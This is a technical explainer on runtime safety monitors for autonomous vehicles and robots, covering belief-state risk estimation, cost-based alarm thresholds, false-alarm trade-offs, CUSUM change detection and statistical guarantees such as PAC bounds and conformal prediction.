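Some of what a single reading hides becomes clear over several readings. State estimation uses this by maintaining a belief, which is a probability for each possible hidden state. After each new reading o, the monitor updates its belief b as follows:

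> b′(s′) = P(o | s′) × Σₛ b(s) P(s′ | s) / P(o)

The sum over s predicts the system's current state from its probable state one step earlier. Multiplying by P(o | s′) then gives more weight to the states that would have made the new reading likely. Dividing by P(o), the overall probability of the reading, makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

For the car, let the hidden state be "ice" or "dry". At each step, an icy road becomes dry with probability 9%, and a dry road becomes icy with probability 1%. A wheel sensor reports a brief slip with probability 60% on ice and 10% on a dry road, where bumps can cause a slip. The belief in ice starts at 10%.

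At the first reading, the probability of ice and a slip is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, and the probability of a dry road and a slip is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Given the slip, the probability of ice is therefore 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.09) = 40%. Before the next reading, the monitor allows for a possible change of surface, which gives 0.4 × 0.91 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 37%. It then repeats the calculation.

The risk is the belief in each state multiplied by the danger of that state, summed over all states. If the initial belief in ice is 10%, and a violation follows in 82% of cases on ice and 2% on a dry road, the risk at the start is 10%, as before.

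| Step | Reading | Belief in ice before the reading | Belief in ice after it | Risk of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | slip | 10% | 40% | 34% |
| 2 | slip | 37% | 78% | 64% |
| 3 | no slip | 71% | 52% | 44% |

After the second slip, a violation is more likely than not, so even a monitor that weighs both errors equally would raise an alarm. If the model is correct, the belief contains everything in the earlier readings that helps predict the future, so the monitor does not need a long window. But if slips were equally likely on both surfaces, the belief would never change from 10%.

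The monitor can also estimate the hidden state with a neural network. *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability* (2021) compared two ways to predict failures from noisy, incomplete readings. One uses a network to predict failures directly from the readings, and the other reconstructs the state first. Both were very accurate, but the two-step method did better overall.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

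The belief update needs a probability for every change of state, and sometimes there isn't one. In *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*, Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021) consider an aircraft on final approach to a runway that a maintenance vehicle may cross. The aircraft's perception module reports the vehicle's position with known error rates, but nobody has a reliable figure for how likely the driver is to cross.

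The model is a Markov decision process, in which some steps are random and others are open choices. A scheduler is a rule that settles all the open choices. For any one scheduler, the monitor can calculate the risk with an ordinary belief. To be safe, it reports the highest risk over all schedulers, which is the risk with the worst driver who fits the observations.

In one example, a vehicle starts on one side of the runway. Under one scheduler, it is equally likely to stay there or move to the middle in the next step. The perception module then reports "middle", which it does with probability 1/3 if the vehicle has stayed and 3/4 if it has moved. The probability is therefore 4/13 that the vehicle is on the side and 9/13 that it is in the middle. Another scheduler gives different probabilities, so the monitor has to track a set of beliefs, each of which can lead to several more at the next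 step.

The monitor can drop any belief that is a weighted average of others, because the highest risk always occurs at a corner of the set of beliefs. But Junges and colleagues prove that some models with 2n + 1 states still have 2ⁿ corners. With n = 20, such a model has 41 states, and the monitor must track more than a million beliefs.

Discarding the less risky beliefs is unsafe because later observations can turn one of them into the riskiest. Rounding small probabilities down to zero is also unsafe. In one example, a monitor rounds a probability of 1/4 to zero, but the next reading is possible only from the state this rules out, so the monitor treats that reading as impossible. There is no limit on how wrong such rounding can make the computed risk.

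Their remedy is to look for the worst scheduler directly, without listing the beliefs:

1. Copy the model once for each reading so far, so that every state has a time attached to it.
2. Send any run that disagrees with a reading back to the start. Only runs that match all the readings reach the end.
3. From each final state, add a step to "violation" with a probability equal to that state's risk.
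4. Use a model checker, a program that analyses such models exhaustively, to find the highest probability of reaching "violation" under any scheduler.

The last step is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time, so the exponential growth disappears. However, the copied model grows with every reading, so it takes up more and more memory.

Junges and colleagues tested both methods on simulated traces, with a limit of one second per answer. On the two versions of the runway problem in which the sensor had a changing hidden state, belief tracking completed none of the 50 traces to 100 steps, while the new method completed all of them. Belief tracking also completed only one trace out of 50 on a robot-avoidance problem with only 2,161 states. The number of states that fit the readings mattered more than the size of the model. When few states fit, belief tracking was sometimes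 the better choice on long traces, because it does not slow down as the trace grows.

Assuming that other drivers will behave as badly as possible leads to needless alarms, as does the strict definition of the ODD. Data can narrow the range of behaviour the monitor must allow for. In *Counter-Example Guided Learning of Bounds on Environment Behavior*, Chen et al. (2019) learned limits that contain the behaviour of others with high probability, and tried the method on recordings of human drivers changing lanes.

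### Learning the model as well

*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach by learning its models from simulated runs. It estimates an interval for each probability, and the monitor reports the highest risk that the intervals allow. Suppose we know only that the initial probability of ice is between 5% and 20%. After one slip, that probability is between 24% and 60%, and the risk is between 21% and 50%, so the monitor reports 50%. States that rarely occur in the simulations have wide intervals, which makes the monitor more cautious where data is scarce.

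They compare their monitors with an "ideal monitor", which outputs η, the true probability of a violation given the readings. They note that even this monitor can misjudge the risk of a particular run, because the readings do not determine the state. On almost all the benchmarks, the learned monitor missed fewer exits than the ideal one at every alarm threshold. This is compatible with the error floor, because the learned monitor overestimates risks and so raises more false alarms. In one benchmark, a version that used single estimates instead of intervals underestimated the risk for almost half of the traces.

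With equal amounts of data, the learned models also did better than two methods that predict risk directly from the readings, as the decision trees in earlier sections do. The comparison somewhat favours the learned models, because the learner receives the hidden states from the simulator and starts with a list of all possible states and the transitions between them. On the two largest benchmarks, every method was far from the ideal monitor.

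### Sensors that fail with the component

The readings discussed so far have been incomplete or noisy, but their errors have been independent of the network's errors. Suppose a network fails in 1% of windows, and a sensor meant to detect these failures is right 99% of the time. The sensor catches nearly every failure if its errors occur at random, but none if they all coincide with the network's failures, even though its accuracy is 99% in both cases. Fog can make the errors coincide when the sensor is a second camera. The same risk supports the advice of Torfah and colleagues to keep TaxiNet's images out of its monitor.

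When one fault can affect every reading, a series of reassuring readings can be evidence of danger. Suppose the wheel sensor reports "no slip" ten times in a row while the surface stays the same. A belief update that assumes a working sensor reduces the probability of ice from 10% to about 0.003%. But suppose that on half of the icy mornings the sensor freezes and reports "no slip" whatever happens. Ten such readings then have a probability of about 50% on ice but only 35% on a dry road, where a working sensor would probably have reported at least one bump. The probability of ice therefore rises from 10% to 14%. A monitor can make this inference only if its developers included the frozen sensor in the model.

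*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a study of mobile-phone networks, examines attacks that falsify the monitor's inputs. It finds that earlier guarantees for such monitors assume either no estimation errors or random ones. An attacker's errors are not random, so a measured error rate no longer limits the damage. Even without an attacker, fog can concentrate a sensor's errors in the moments when the system fails, so an error rate averaged over all weather is a poor guide there too.

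*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists further ways a monitor can stop reflecting the system's actual state. Sensors can degrade or adapt over the years while the monitor stays the same, and a fault in the connection between sensor and monitor can corrupt the data.

Using different kinds of signal helps, provided they fail for different reasons. After their runway-detection experiment, Dario and colleagues recommend first filtering out clearly unfamiliar images, then using the network's internal values to judge only the rest.

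### Variables that nobody has listed

*Introspective Environment Modeling* (Seshia, 2019) distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty about a system's surroundings. Engineers may know the equations but not the values of some parameters, such as road friction. They may know the relevant variables, such as the positions of other cars, but not how these change. Or they may not know which variables and agents exist. Belief tracking can handle unknown parameters, and leaving choices open in the model can represent unknown behaviour, but neither can account for a variable that is missing from the model.

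In some of their benchmarks, Skurka and colleagues withheld some of the system's variables from the learner, so the guarantee that the model converges to the true one no longer applied. In a simplified game of snakes and ladders, the monitor underestimated some risks, although it was designed to overestimate them. Kim and colleagues partly remedied the problem for learned models by training with additional sensors and then running with only the ordinary camera. The model can then learn that temperature matters and use traces of it in the images. This made the robot safer but more cautious, and the method cannot recover information that the images do not contain.

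Seshia proposes starting from the system, which the engineers know, and using an algorithm to analyse the controller and sensors and find an assumption about the surroundings that is sufficient for safety. A monitor must be able to check the assumption quickly from the sensor readings, and the assumption should fail well before the system violates the safety rule. It should also be as weak as possible, so that the system can operate in as many environments as possible.

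His example is a car travelling at 20 metres per second past a line of slower cars, any of which might pull out. He assumes a braking distance of 40 metres. He needs no assumptions about cars further ahead than that, because the car can stop before it reaches them. For the two cars within range, he derives limits on sideways speed of 1 metre per second for the nearer one and 0.5 for the other. The monitor checks these limits at every step and needs no information about what the other drivers intend.

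The second limit is too high because Seshia allows 2 seconds for the stop. The stop takes 4 seconds, as in the first section's braking example, so a car near the end of the braking distance has twice as long to drift across, and its limit should be about half as high. The method still works with this correction, but the example also shows how a hidden variable can return. The braking distance depends on the road surface, and Seshia gives a typical range of 24 to 48 metres. On black ice it would be much longer, and cars that had needed no assumption would then be within the braking distance.

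He applies the method only to a small discrete problem, using an algorithm that he and others published in 2014. Car A must keep car B in view on a road of ten squares, while car C may get in between. The algorithm first checks whether any controller can guarantee this. If none can, it builds a graph of all the ways the other cars can force a failure. It then looks for the lowest-weight set of moves to forbid, where each move must come at least T steps before any failure. For T = 1, it found three such moves, all from a single starting position. When the other cars make one of these moves, the monitor hands control to the human driver.

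Seshia acknowledges that the graph becomes too large for realistic problems, that the method needs a road divided into squares, and that the sensor model is very simple. The demonstration also lists all three cars and their possible positions in advance, so it deals with unknown behaviour but leaves unknown variables, the case that motivated the idea, for future work. The method also requires the car's sensors to pick up any threat in time. They do in the driving example because the laser scanner covers the whole scene, but a laser scanner that measures positions and speeds would not detect the ice.

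## How should false alarms be traded against missed exits?

Even if a monitor correctly estimates a one in ten chance that a car will slide out of its lane on an icy bend, it still has to either raise an alarm or stay silent. An unnecessary stop delays the car by a few seconds, while a slide can kill someone, so the choice has to depend on how much harm each error would do.

### A threshold from the costs

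Let c_false be the cost of a false alarm and c_miss the cost of a missed exit. As before, η is the probability that a violation follows within the prediction horizon, given the observation window. The expected cost of each choice is:

> alarm: (1 − η) × c_false
>
> silence: η × c_miss

An alarm is the cheaper choice when η × c_miss is larger than (1 − η) × c_false. Solving for η gives the rule:

> raise an alarm if η > c_false / (c_false + c_miss)

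If a missed exit is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should act when the risk of an exit reaches 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. It then brakes before the icy bend, where the risk is 10%. It gives no alarm if only one run in a thousand ends in a violation, although the strict definition of the ODD would require one there too.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives this threshold for any choice between two classes and warns that people often assign costs that contradict each other. His example is a published dataset on bank loans, whose cost table treats refusing a good customer as worse than refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same either way. The mistake comes from measuring different entries against different baselines.

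For the car, one can avoid this by listing all four outcomes with "drives on safely" as the zero point:

| | A violation would follow | No violation would follow |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 1 (the stop) | 1 (the stop) |
| **No alarm** | 100 (the crash) | 0 |

A stop costs 1 whether or not the car needed it, and a crash costs 100. The extra cost of a false alarm is therefore 1 − 0 = 1, and the extra cost of a missed exit, c_miss, is 100 − 1 = 99, which again gives a threshold of 1%. If braking prevents only half of the crashes, a correct alarm costs 1 + 50 = 51 on average, c_miss falls to 100 − 51 = 49, and the threshold rises to 2%. A less effective fallback justifies fewer alarms because each alarm prevents fewer crashes.

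Standard software does not apply this rule automatically. The documentation for scikit-learn, the library Cluitmans used for his decision trees, gives a default threshold of 50%, which is suitable only when false alarms and missed exits are equally harmful. Scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* warns that this default is probably not the best choice.

An engineer can lower the threshold directly or reweight the training examples. By Elkan's formula, counting each safe window 1/99 as much as a dangerous one makes a learner with a built-in threshold of 50% behave as if its threshold were 1%. Torfah and colleagues used weights for TaxiNet. Elkan prefers to train on unweighted data and apply the threshold to the estimated probabilities, because he finds that reweighting has little effect on how a decision tree grows.

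This approach needs good estimates of small probabilities. If 20 safe windows and no dangerous ones reach an end point of the tree, the raw estimate of risk at that point is zero, which 20 windows are far too few to justify. Laplace smoothing, a common correction, adds one imaginary window of each kind and gives 1/22, or 4.5%. With a threshold of 1%, the monitor would stay silent at that end point only after 98 safe windows and no dangerous ones.

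The estimates also depend on how often violations occur in the training data, and a simulator that searches for failures produces far too many. Elkan gives a correction, which is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen:

> corrected odds = estimated odds × (real odds of a violation / odds in the training data)

Suppose that one in 10 training windows precedes a violation, but only one in 10,000 does on the road. A window with an estimated risk of 50% has odds of 1. The correction multiplies these odds by (1/9,999) / (1/9), or about 0.0009, so the real risk is about 0.09%, well below the threshold. The formula assumes that dangerous windows in the simulator resemble dangerous windows on the road, and that safe windows in the simulator resemble safe ones on the road. A sampler that takes most of its failures from one stretch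 of runway, as in the TaxiNet study, violates this assumption.

### When exits are rare

A monitor can have impressive error rates and still be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm. Suppose that one window in 10,000 precedes a violation, and that a monitor catches 99% of these windows with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A million windows include 100 dangerous ones, of which it catches 99. They also include 999,900 safe ones, and 1% of those is 9,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are right is:

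> 99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

At ten windows a second, the monitor raises about 360 false alarms an hour. The table compares it with a monitor that never raises an alarm and one that catches fewer dangerous windows but has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. The penalty is 1 for a false alarm and 99 for a missed dangerous window.

| | No alarms ever | Catches 99%, false-alarm rate 1% | Catches 90%, false-alarm rate 0.001% |
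|---|---|---|---|
| Windows classified correctly | 99.99% | 99% | 99.998% |
| Alarms that are right | – | 1% | 90% |
| False alarms per hour | 0 | 360 | 0.36 |
| Cost per million windows | 9,900 | 10,098 | 1,000 |

The monitor that catches 99% of dangerous windows is slightly worse than no monitor. The average risk when it raises an alarm is just under 1%, which is below the threshold that justifies an alarm. The monitor in the last column misses ten times as many dangerous windows but results in a tenth of the loss. Accuracy, the share of windows classified correctly, is a poor guide because a monitor that never raises an alarm scores 99.99%.

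People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge an alarm by the monitor's error rates and forget how rare the danger is. Axelsson (1999) applied the same arithmetic to software that detects intruders in computer networks. He concluded that the false-alarm rate limits such a detector's usefulness and must be around 1 in 100,000, which may be unattainable. The problem also affects collision warnings for drivers. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, cite naturalistic driving data confirming that only a small share of these warnings precede a near-collision.

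### Errors per window and per run

The false-alarm rate per window does not determine how often the car brakes on a journey, which is what passengers notice. A 30-second run at ten windows a second contains 300 windows. If false alarms occur independently in 1% of them, the chance of at least one in a safe run is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. But neighbouring windows share most of their readings, so false alarms tend to come in bursts. If each burst lasts ten windows, the same 1% rate produces 360 false alarms an hour but only 36 interruptions, and about 26% of safe runs contain at least one.

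*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) describes the same difference for a monitor that reads a language model's output as it appears and raises an alarm when the model starts to make things up. The texts are about 120 tokens (words or parts of words) long, so limiting false alarms to 1% of the texts without hallucinations requires a false-alarm rate of roughly 1 in 10,000 per token.

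Missed exits differ from false alarms because a single early alarm is enough. With a horizon of 43 steps, each violation has up to 43 windows before it in which an alarm would be correct, so a hundred dangerous runs can contain 4,300 such windows. A monitor that misses 1% of them misses 43. Those could be one window in each of 43 runs, which does little harm, or all 43 in a single run, which then ends in a crash. A monitor that catches only the last window before each violation gets some credit in a count of windows but prevents no violations.

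The most useful measures are the number of interruptions per hour and the share of dangerous runs in which an alarm came early enough for the fallback to work. Per-window rates are still useful for training, since the learner classifies windows.

### What waiting costs

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to act only after several alarms in a row. Suppose a car's monitor checks ten windows a second and false alarms occur independently in 1% of them. Three in a row then have a probability of one in a million, so the car would brake needlessly about once in 28 hours instead of 360 times an hour. Waiting for three alarms delays braking by at least 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 72 km/h travels 4 metres. It also makes the monitor slightly more likely to miss real danger. If it detects each dangerous window independently with probability 99%, it detects three in a row with probability 97%.

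Smoothing is much less effective when false alarms come in bursts. Suppose that false alarms still occur in 1% of windows, but each one has an 80% chance of being followed by another in the next window. About 72 bursts then occur each hour, and 64% of them last for at least three windows. The smoothing rule therefore allows about 46 interruptions an hour, instead of one every 28 hours.

Counting alarms also discards information about how strong the evidence was. The cumulative sum (CUSUM), a method that the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps it. It assumes that the readings follow one distribution, p₀, in normal conditions and another, p₁, after some change, such as driving onto ice. After each reading x, the monitor updates a running score:

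> Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln(p₁(xₜ) / p₀(xₜ)))

A reading that is more likely after the change raises the score, and one that is more likely in normal conditions lowers it. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold h. The score never falls below zero, so evidence of ice does not first have to cancel out an hour of readings from dry road.

The wheel sensor from the previous section has a 60% chance of reporting a slip on ice and a 10% chance on a dry road. Each reported slip adds ln(0.6/0.1), or about 1.8, to the score, and each reading without a slip subtracts about 0.8. The readings "no slip, slip, no slip, slip, slip" give scores of 0, 1.8, 1.0, 2.8 and 4.6.

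The engineer chooses the threshold h based on how many false alarms are acceptable. According to *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019), the average time to a false alarm is at least eʰ steps. At ten readings a second, an hour is 36,000 steps, so a threshold of ln 36,000 ≈ 10.5 is enough to keep false alarms to no more than one an hour on average, and six slips in a row would reach it.

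After the change, each reading raises the score by an average amount D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. Its unit is the nat, a measure of information based on natural logarithms. If γ is the average number of steps between false alarms, the average delay before a correct alarm is roughly:

> delay ≈ ln γ / D

With 0.5 nats per step and one false alarm per 36,000 steps, the delay is 10.5 / 0.5, or about 21 steps. The wheel sensor provides 0.75 nats per step, which reduces the delay to 14 steps.

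Detection delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, so making false alarms much rarer adds little delay. At 0.5 nats of information per step, making them ten times rarer adds only 4.6 steps. Going from one an hour to one in a thousand hours increases the delay from 21 steps to 35. A better sensor reduces the delay more than tolerating more false alarms does, because doubling the information per step halves the delay.

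The usual standard, as stated in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026), is the shortest worst-case average delay for a given limit on the false-alarm rate. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) reports that CUSUM achieves this exactly for every such limit, so no other way of processing the same readings does better by that standard.

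The theory also connects errors per step with errors per run. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows that the time to a false alarm approximately follows an exponential distribution when false alarms are rare. If a monitor averages one false alarm an hour, the chance of at least one is 0.8% in a 30-second run and 86% in a two-hour drive.

These results assume that the developers know both distributions, that the readings are independent apart from the change, and that the change is sudden. Fog that thickens over several minutes meets none of these assumptions well. In Itkin's experiments, real detectors were much slower than the theoretical minimum. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the formula gave a minimum delay of about 1.3 tokens. The best learned detectors averaged 11 to 13 tokens on the errors they caught, which were fewer than a third of the total.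 With the missed errors included, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens.

Itkin attributes most of the gap to the learned score, which captured only about 22% of the information in the readings. At that efficiency, the 21 steps above would become 94. The 1.3-token minimum is doubtful, though, because it comes from a simple bell-curve model of the readings, and a CUSUM based on that model took 41 tokens.

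Waiting for evidence also uses up warning time. A monitor that needs 21 steps of evidence must start receiving it 21 steps before the fallback has to start. Looking further ahead would compensate but would also cause more false alarms. Jones, in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, describes this dilemma for collision warnings. An earlier alert gives the driver more time to respond but also leaves more time for the hazard to disappear without any action.

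### Measuring a monitor that intervenes

When a monitor controls the brakes, false and correct alarms both end with a stationary car and no crash. Cluitmans therefore used the alarm rate (the share of runs with an alarm) and the violation rate (the share with a violation). The two must be read together, because a monitor can get a perfect violation rate by always raising an alarm, or a perfect alarm rate by never raising one. Together they measure the whole system, including the brakes, which the false-negative rate leaves out. Cluitmans adds that the right balance depends on the system, so two monitors can be impossible to rank until someone decides how to weigh alarms against violations.

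The two rates also limit how many alarms can have been needless, provided the developer knows the violation rate without a monitor. Call the alarm rate A, the violation rate without the monitor V, and the violation rate with it V′. At most V of the runs needed an alarm. At least V − V′ did, because the fallback prevented that many violations. The share of runs with a needless alarm therefore lies between:

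> A − V and A − (V − V′)

For Cluitmans's hardest scenario, this gives an upper limit of 44.05% of all runs, compared with the minimum of 38.65% calculated earlier. The calculation assumes that both versions face the same situations and that braking itself causes no crashes.

A developer cannot repeat a run on the road, but can have the monitor record its alarms without acting on them while a human drives. This identifies most false alarms, because the car carries on and nothing happens. If the driver also brakes, the developer cannot tell whether the alarm was false, because braking, like an intervention by the monitor, hides what would otherwise have happened.

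### The case for never missing an exit

Some engineers would rather not trade the two errors at all. A one-sided monitor may raise false alarms but never misses an exit, at least within the model used to prove this. Its developers don't have to put a price on a human life or estimate η, which they may get badly wrong. Junges and colleagues follow this reasoning by designing their monitors for the worst driver who fits the observations. Industry often does something similar without a proof. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes a "fail-safe approach" in almost all safety-related workplaces, where engineers set alarm thresholds so low that the slightest deviation triggers an alarm, and most alarms are false.

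Torfah and colleagues reject one-sided monitors as generally too conservative. They argue that people typically ignore a monitor that raises many alarms, which defeats its purpose. They would allow both kinds of error but treat a missed exit as worse, so that the monitor almost always raises an alarm when one is needed.

False alarms can be dangerous even when they trigger an automatic brake, which does not disregard alarms as a person might. Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević point out in *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation* that the driver behind may not expect sudden braking on a clear road and may crash into the car.

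This danger sets a lower limit on any sensible threshold. Suppose an emergency stop has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a crash as bad as the one it is meant to prevent. Even if the passengers' time is worth nothing, c_false is then a thousandth of the cost of a crash, and the threshold is 0.1%. Braking at a risk of 0.01% would cause more crashes than it prevented. A monitor that never misses an exit has to brake at that risk, so such a monitor makes sense only when the fallback is almost harmless, such as slowing gently.

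Mehmed and colleagues show that better design can sometimes remove false alarms without increasing misses. In their system, a planner proposes a path and a monitor checks that the path lies inside the free space it computes from its own sensor data. The monitor's estimate of free space is simpler and less precise than the planner's, so it may flag a safe path as too close to an obstacle. To prevent this, they send the monitor's estimate to the planner, which then plans within the area that is free in both estimates.

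Mehmed and colleagues used a model checker to prove that an abstract model of this design raises no false alarms, assuming that at most one of its separate units fails at a time. Their proof did not cover missed exits. With this design, the car may have to take a less comfortable path, for example by moving to the far lane. The planner must also accept the extra input, which a black-box network that reads only camera images cannot do.

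### Do people ignore frequent alarms?

Many fallbacks depend on a person, and people tend to disregard a system after false alarms, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. There is good evidence for this effect in hospitals. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* compared two groups of 15 care providers who responded to patient monitors. One group heard fewer alarms because the alarm limits had been adjusted to the patient's condition, and that group answered a larger share of its alarms.

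The evidence from driving is mixed. In *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, Weibull, Norell and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people in a driving simulator three alerts each that an emergency vehicle was approaching from behind, one of which was false. Drivers whose first alert was true delayed the emergency vehicle by 1.58 seconds on average, compared with 8.45 seconds at the first true alert for drivers who had already received a false one.

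Receiving the false alert first had a large effect, but the order no longer mattered by the third alert, when every driver had received one true and one false alert. The task was to make way for someone else, and drivers may react differently when they are in danger themselves.

*Impact of Road Event Recognition Reliability in Autonomous Vehicles on Driver Trust* (Chen and Liu, 2025) found almost the opposite. In a simulator, 60 people rode in a self-driving car that sometimes asked them to take over. After the car had failed to warn of an obstacle, they were 0.41 seconds slower at the next takeover. After a false alarm they were 0.14 seconds faster, though that difference could be chance. They also trusted a car that raised false alarms more than one that missed obstacles.

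The share of alarms that are false may explain part of the disagreement. Weibull and colleagues cite earlier experiments with collision warnings in which a few false alarms did not change how people drove, but warnings that were mostly false did. In Chen and Liu's least reliable condition, the car made about 6 errors in 15 events over 18 minutes. That is at most 20 false alarms an hour, compared with 360 for the monitor whose alarms are right 1% of the time. Their result is good evidence that drivers forgive occasional false alarms, but little evidence about how they respond to a monitor that is nearly always wrong.

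Drivers seem to cope better with inaccurate timing. Song and Wolfe showed 46 young drivers short dashcam videos and asked them to locate the hazard in each. When a beep sounded half a second before the hazard appeared, drivers located it correctly 77 milliseconds after it appeared, on average, compared with 289 milliseconds when the beep and the hazard came together. Even a beep a tenth of a second too late was better than none. Every video contained a hazard, so no beep was a false alarm. Song and Wolfe report conflicting earlier results on false alarms. Many studies found that people complied less with warnings when some were false, but several simulator studies found that drivers braked sooner with warnings than without, even when more than 20% of the warnings were false.

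If people do respond less, the cost rule needs adjusting, because it treats each window as a separate decision. An extra alarm at a risk of 2% may be justified on its own, yet it can make the driver slower to respond to a later alarm at a risk of 90%. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of exits and its driver heeds half of the alarms. It prevents at most 49.5% of the violations. A monitor with a higher threshold that catches only 90% of exits, but whose driver heeds 95% of the alarms, can prevent up to 85.5%. To choose between them, a manufacturer would have to test both thresholds with drivers for long enough that the false alarms affect how they respond.

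## What can be guaranteed about a monitor, and when does the guarantee fail?

Before trying a threshold on drivers, a manufacturer would want to know how often the monitor fails to warn that the system is about to leave its safe operating region. A finite set of runs gives only an estimate of this miss rate, and a lucky sample can make a bad monitor look good. Statistical guarantees limit how far the estimate is likely to be from the true rate, assuming future runs resemble the recorded ones.

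### Probably approximately correct monitors

The probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee that comes with many learning algorithms limits the monitor's error rate to a small number ε, except for a small chance δ that the training data were misleading:

> P(error rate of the learned monitor ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability in the guarantee refers to the random draw of the training data. Once trained, the monitor has a fixed error rate, and we cannot tell from the guarantee whether that rate exceeds the guaranteed limit.

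The amount of data needed depends on how many monitors the learner can choose from, because among many candidates some will fit the data by luck. If the learner picks one of N candidates and its choice classifies every training example correctly, the textbook requirement is:

> n ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For example, a decision tree that applies three yes-or-no tests in a row, each chosen from a list of 20, has seven tests and eight verdicts in total. There are 20⁷ × 2⁸ such trees, or about 330 billion. With ε and δ both at 1%, the learner needs about 3,100 examples.

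Contradictory labels usually mean that no tree fits every example. A weaker guarantee is still available, namely that every tree's error rate on the training data is within ε of its real one:

> n ≥ ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²)

This takes about 159,000 examples. They have to be independent, and neighbouring windows are not, so it is safest to assume that this means one window from each of 159,000 runs. Even then, the guarantee is only relative to the best tree available. If the best tree is wrong in 10% of windows, the learned one may be wrong in 12%. Torfah and colleagues describe a PAC monitor as correct on most traces, which is true only if that accuracy is possible with the available readings and the chosen type of monitor.

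### Testing a finished monitor

Testing a single finished monitor on fresh runs takes less data, because there is only one candidate. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result from 1963, gives the number of independent runs needed to measure its error rate to within t, except with probability δ:

> n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

A margin of one percentage point at 99% confidence requires about 26,500 runs (5.3 / 0.0002). An upper limit alone requires about 23,000.

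A monitor that makes no errors in the test needs far fewer runs. If its real error rate were 1% or more, its chance of completing n runs without an error would be at most 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 1% at n = 459. So 459 runs without an error show, at 99% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. However, a monitor with a real error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass this test only 10% of the time. A test that allows one error needs 662 runs, and the engineer has to choose it before seeing the results.

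The guarantee also depends on which errors the test counts. If one run in 1,000 ends in a violation, a monitor that never raises an alarm is wrong in only 0.1% of runs, and it passes the 460-run test 63% of the time. To limit missed exits, all 460 runs must be ones that would end in a violation without the monitor. Collecting that many would take about 460,000 ordinary runs.

### Setting the threshold from recorded violations

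Conformal prediction, a statistical method for attaching error limits to any predictor, can work with fewer violations. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, use it to set the alarm threshold of a warning system. For a monitor that estimates risk, the procedure could look like this:

1. Collect n runs that ended in a violation, with no intervention, and that played no part in training.
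2. Score each run by the highest risk the monitor estimated while an alarm would still have been in time.
3. Sort the scores and set the threshold at the k-th smallest.
4. In operation, raise an alarm whenever the estimated risk reaches the threshold.

The next run that heads for a violation will also have a score. Assume that it is exchangeable with the recorded runs, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 runs is equally likely. Its score is then equally likely to rank anywhere from lowest to highest. The monitor misses the run only if the score is below the threshold, which puts it among the k lowest:

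> P(missing the next violation) ≤ k / (n + 1)

With 99 recorded violations and k = 5, the limit is 5%. Setting k = 1 gives the strictest limit possible with 99 violations, which is 1%. A limit of 0.1% needs at least 999 violations. Luo and colleagues prove that monitors that use only the ranking of the scores cannot avoid this requirement without many false alarms. With 99 violations, any such monitor could keep to 0.1% only by raising an alarm in at least 90% of safe situations.

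The conformal guarantee does not depend on how accurate the risk estimate is. In one experiment, Luo and colleagues predicted whether a robot would fail to pick up an object. With the limit on missed failures set at 5%, the system missed 5% of the failures and raised false alarms for 11% of the successful grasps. When they replaced the predictor's output with random numbers, the share of missed failures stayed within the limit, but the false-alarm rate rose to between 90% and 95%. A conformal limit on missed exits therefore has to be reported with a measured false-alarm rate.

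Another test used a driver warning system on traffic recorded in Boston and Singapore. The system had only 50 to 70 dangerous examples for calibration, yet it stayed within the limit and raised false alarms in well under 1% of safe cases. An example counted as dangerous if another road user came within a chosen distance, weighted by direction, which is a much milder event than a crash.

The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 violations that developers could have collected. For any one set, the true miss rate is above 5% about 44% of the time and above 10% about one time in 40. A PAC guarantee applies to the particular set collected, and Luo and colleagues write that it needs on the order of 1/ε² examples instead of 1/ε. This comparison relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which overestimates the number needed when errors are rare. By the same calculation as for the 460 runs, setting the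 threshold at the lowest of 90 scores gives 99% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%. Developers with 99 violations can therefore get the stronger guarantee by choosing k = 1 and accepting more false alarms.

Luo and colleagues add that the limit applies to each future run separately, so failures may still occur together. Simultaneous failures matter more to a manufacturer, whose whole fleet might fail on the same foggy morning, than to a driver who meets one dangerous situation in a lifetime.

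Developers of robot arms often calibrate monitors on successful runs alone, which limits the rate of false alarms but not of missed failures. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) sets the threshold at the highest score from 19 successful runs, so the next successful run has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding it. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) gives the same kind of limit on the probability of a false alarm at any point in a successful run.

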